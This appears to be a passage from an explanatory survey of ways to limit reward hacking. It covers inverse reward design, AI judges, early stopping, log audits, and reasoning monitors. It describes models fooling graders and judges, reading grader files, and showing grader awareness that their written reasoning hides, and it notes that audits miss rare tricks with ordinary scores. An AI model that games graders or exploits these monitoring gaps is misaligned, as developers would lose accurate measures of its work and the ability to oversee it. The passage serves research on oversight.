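Another approach is to trust the written objective less. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an AI system should treat a reward function as evidence of what its writer wanted in the situations the writer had in mind. A cleaning robot whose reward was written for offices would then act cautiously in a laboratory, where the same reward might not express what people want. Booth and colleagues' findings support this view of how people write rewards, since at least 11 of the 25 functions that worked in the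 easy layouts failed when the food and water were in opposite corners. The system still has to recognise which situations the writer did not consider.

Developers can also replace a written rule with an AI judge, or combine the two. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based program for grading mathematics rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An AI judge rejected 16% of correct answers and accepted 34% of wrong ones. Having the judge review only the answers that the rule rejects would allow more correct answers to be accepted, but it would also let a model earn reward by fooling the judge.

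Limiting training gives the model fewer chances to find a flaw. With 10,000 attempts instead of ten million, a flaw that turns up once in a million attempts would have only a 1% chance of appearing. Developers can also stop when the grader's scores and the real quality of the answers begin to diverge. That happened after about 250 training steps in one study in the survey and after about 450 in another. The researchers knew this only because they had a second, more trustworthy measure. A developer who has such a measure would probably prefer to train on it, if it is cheap enough, and training could then exploit its flaws too. Shorter training also leaves the model with less of the ability the developer wanted.

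Monitoring can catch tricks that the grader misses. In *Avalon-M1*, the developers searched their logs for sessions that read the grader's files or downloaded outside code, and for large groups of sessions with identical scores. They also checked what the work from the three best sessions in each environment actually did. With 147 environments, each audit covered 441 sessions, or between 0.4% and 4% of the total. Such an audit should find a trick that many sessions use or that earns the highest scores, but it could miss a rare trick with an ordinary score.

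A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning has a different gap, because it can miss what the model doesn't write down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which researchers examined the model's internal activity during training. In about 5% of the sampled sessions, the researchers found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned one.
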